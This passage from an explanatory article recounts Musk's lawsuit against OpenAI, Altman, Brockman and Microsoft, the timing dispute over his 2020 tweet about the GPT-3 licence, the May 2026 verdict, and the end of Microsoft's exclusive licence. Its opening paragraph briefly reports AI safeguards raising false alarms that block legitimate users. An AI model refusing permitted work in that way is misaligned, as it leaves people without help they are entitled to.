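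Safeguards also create problems for legitimate users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page links to an announcement that the company had changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to substantially reduce false alarms. Researchers also have difficulty knowing which part of a system produced an answer, as Michaelov and colleagues describe. A researcher who tests Fable 5 on a question that Anthropic considers risky may be measuring Opus 4.8 instead.

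## The licence in court and the end of exclusivity, 2024 to 2026

On 5 August 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in California, and that November he added Microsoft as a defendant. At the trial in 2026, Microsoft used his Twitter post about the GPT-3 licence, written more than five years earlier, to argue that he had waited too long to sue, and the jury found that he had. Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive around the same time, without a court order.

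### What Musk alleged

Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million. He argued that it had started as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity, then abandoned that mission to enrich its insiders and Microsoft, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman day 9 Microsoft, OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). By the time of the trial he was pursuing two claims against OpenAI and its leaders, Fortune (2026) reported, for breach of charitable trust (using money given for a charitable purpose for something else) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

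Musk wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, reverse OpenAI's 2025 conversion into a public benefit corporation, and return the gains to the nonprofit. His damages expert had estimated the gains at up to $134 billion, a figure the judge questioned, according to GeekWire. None of his claims was specifically about GPT-3. The licence mattered at trial mainly because Musk had publicly objected to it on a known date.

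### The deadlines

According to FindLaw, people have three years to sue for breach of charitable trust once they have reason to, but only two for unjust enrichment. Microsoft argued that the three-year limit applied to the claim against it. Its deadline fell later than OpenAI's because Musk sued Microsoft later.

| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Too late if Musk had reason to sue before | Time from the post to that date |
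|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Three years | 5 August 2021 | More than 10 months |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI, Altman, Brockman | Two years | 5 August 2022 | More than 22 months |
| Aiding the breach of trust | Microsoft | Three years | November 2021 | More than 13 months |

Musk posted his criticism on 24 September 2020, well before all three dates. By then OpenAI had created its capped-profit company, received Microsoft's first $1 billion and opened the API. So Musk had to persuade the jury that he had not known enough to sue until later.

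Musk said he realised only in late 2022 that Altman and Brockman had breached the trust. Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI convinced him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. If the jury had believed him, all three claims would have been filed in time.

Musk's lawyers pointed out that the $10 billion deal gave Microsoft access to OpenAI's intellectual property. This was awkward for them because Microsoft had been entitled to use GPT-3's underlying technology since September 2020, and Musk had complained about it within two days. But the $10 billion deal was ten times the size of the 2019 investment, and a person could reasonably object to it after tolerating the earlier one.

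OpenAI (2025) had asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to rule for it without a trial, arguing in part that Musk's claims fell outside the time limits. She refused in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, leaving the jury to consider what Musk had known and when.

### The post in court

Russell Cohen, Microsoft's lead lawyer, cross-examined Musk on 30 April 2026. He first got Musk to acknowledge earlier testimony that he was "literal" and "said what he meant", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Then he showed the jury the Twitter thread and asked about Musk's statement that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Musk confirmed that he had written it, and Cohen ended his questioning.

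Only Musk's belief in 2020 mattered for the time limits, so Cohen did not have to show that the statement was true. The defendants could continue to deny that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, as Altman had done publicly in 2023.

Musk answered that he had meant what he wrote, but that Altman had later reassured him. He recalled telling Altman that the Microsoft deal made OpenAI look "hypocritical" and that the company should "at least change the name", as Lopatto and Robertson (2026) reported from the courtroom. He said Altman told him that OpenAI was keeping to its mission and was free to release its technology to the public. Musk gave this as his reason for not suing.

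This explanation is reasonable in principle, since someone who suspects a wrong may drop the matter after a convincing denial. But the reassurance was doubtful for GPT-3, because even if OpenAI was free to publish other models, publishing GPT-3's weights would have made Microsoft's exclusive licence nearly worthless.

A better argument for Musk was that the post and the lawsuit were about different things. In 2020 he had complained about secrecy and Microsoft's influence. In court he complained that people had profited from a charity, and he testified that he had not objected to the 2019 and 2021 investments because OpenAI had capped the investors' returns. Someone could dislike the GPT-3 licence without believing that anyone was stealing from the nonprofit. However, the phrase "captured by Microsoft" suggests that Musk already saw a threat to the charity, and he had just agreed that he said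 what he meant.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, also challenged Musk's commitment to openness by establishing that Musk's AI company, xAI, was a for-profit business and had not published its latest models.

In his closing argument Cohen returned to the post. "We just ask you to remember one thing, the tweet," he told the jury.

### Kevin Scott's email of March 2018

Musk's lawyers also had an embarrassing document, an internal email written by Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, on 7 March 2018, more than two years before the GPT-3 licence. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for-profit thing on its back".

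The email shows that Scott, who later announced the GPT-3 licence, had seen the objection well before Musk's post. Musk saw the email as evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI might be abandoning its purpose and invested anyway.

Scott testified that he had been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue the plans it was pitching to Microsoft, not raising a larger question about its mission. He said he had worried that the talks would be "a big distraction", because both companies were behind Google and OpenAI had recently left Microsoft's cloud for Google's. The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board. Later in 2018, over dinner with Altman, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board.

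That answered his question about Hoffman, but it did not show that other donors knew or approved. Scott's explanation does not fit the email very well either, because he had written about donors in the plural and called his objection ideological. He also testified that when he wrote the email, he did not know whether OpenAI was publishing its technology as open source. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier email in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet". Scott confirmed receiving it.

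Cohen argued that Microsoft had taken the time to get answers before investing. Michael Wetter, who led corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk" in its checks, GeekWire reported. When Musk's lawyer asked whether Microsoft had specifically checked that the deal complied with nonprofit law, Scott said he did not know, because other people had handled the legal work.

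### What the trial added about GPT-3

The trial revealed little about why OpenAI chose to sell GPT-3 through an API. Gonzalez Rogers kept the case away from the safety reasons OpenAI had given in 2020. When the lawyers argued about what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could tell the jury about catastrophic risk, she said, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI". Witnesses talked mainly about money, control and what the founders had said to one another.

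More emerged about why Microsoft wanted to work with OpenAI. In the memo of June 2019 that asked Microsoft's board to approve the first investment, Scott had argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer with demands so heavy that Microsoft would learn what equipment it had to build. Microsoft, unlike Google, had no such workload. Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Microsoft therefore benefited from GPT-3 before putting the model into any product, because it learned from the training how to build and run large AI systems.

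Wetter's testimony also bears on Musk's claim that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. He acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit company, up from 85% in 2019, and held effective approval rights over major corporate transactions. He added that Microsoft had never rejected a request, so Musk's lawyers could not point to a formal veto. This is only weak evidence of OpenAI's independence, because a company that needs its investor's approval may not ask for things it expects the investor to refuse.

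### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow its verdict, but she accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026) and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

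*Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026) reported that the jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing, and so did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. GeekWire's statement that the jury found the defendants "not liable on all claims" is correct but could mislead readers into thinking that the jury had rejected Musk's account of what OpenAI did. It is also wrong to cite the trial as support for that account.

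Nobody can tell how much the post about GPT-3 influenced the jurors. They did not have to give reasons, and they had seen plenty of other evidence about what Musk knew before August 2021. They had reviewed his emails with the other founders about creating a for-profit company and heard Savitt question him about a 2018 term sheet and the investments of 2019 and 2021.

The jury may not have needed the post to clear Microsoft, whose lawyer had relied on it most. Local News Matters explained that Microsoft could not be liable for aiding a breach that Musk was too late to sue over, so the claim against it failed when the main claim did. Still, the post was probably among the easiest pieces of evidence for a juror to remember, because it was short, public and dated, and Musk had written it himself.

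Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). He wrote that the only question was when, not whether, Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves, but the jury had made no finding that they had.

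Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would have difficulty on appeal because the dispute over timing was about facts. Appeals courts are generally reluctant to overturn a jury's findings of fact and more willing to correct mistakes of law. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that, a week after the verdict, Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims. There was no sign of a ruling from the Ninth Circuit by early December 2026.

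### How Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive

On 27 April 2026, as jury selection began, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had amended their partnership, which by then covered far more than GPT-3. The $10 billion deal had given Microsoft a larger stake and access to OpenAI's intellectual property. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, and OpenAI agreed to spend $250 billion on Azure. OpenAI said then that Microsoft's rights to its intellectual property were still exclusive.

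In 2020, only Microsoft had called the licence exclusive. This time, both companies published the same list of terms in the same words, OpenAI doing so in *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*.

| | GPT-3 licence, September 2020 | Amended agreement, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Microsoft may use | GPT-3's underlying technology | OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products |
| Whether others may receive a licence | No | Yes |
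| How long it lasts | Not announced | Through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI may serve customers | Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider | Any cloud, though products normally come to Azure first |

Microsoft will no longer pay OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share until 2030, up to a fixed total, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. Amazon was the first to benefit, moving the next day to offer OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Large cloud companies like Amazon had lost the most from the exclusive licence in 2020.

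The new terms also removed the clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI had presented its AGI exception as a way to keep the most powerful systems from belonging to one investor. Microsoft has lost its exclusivity, but it no longer risks losing access to those systems before 2032. OpenAI can license them to other companies, which partly makes up for the clause's removal, but it is not required to.

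The non-exclusive licence is still a private contract and gives the public no right to the weights. It also came too late to affect GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn from its API in January 2024.
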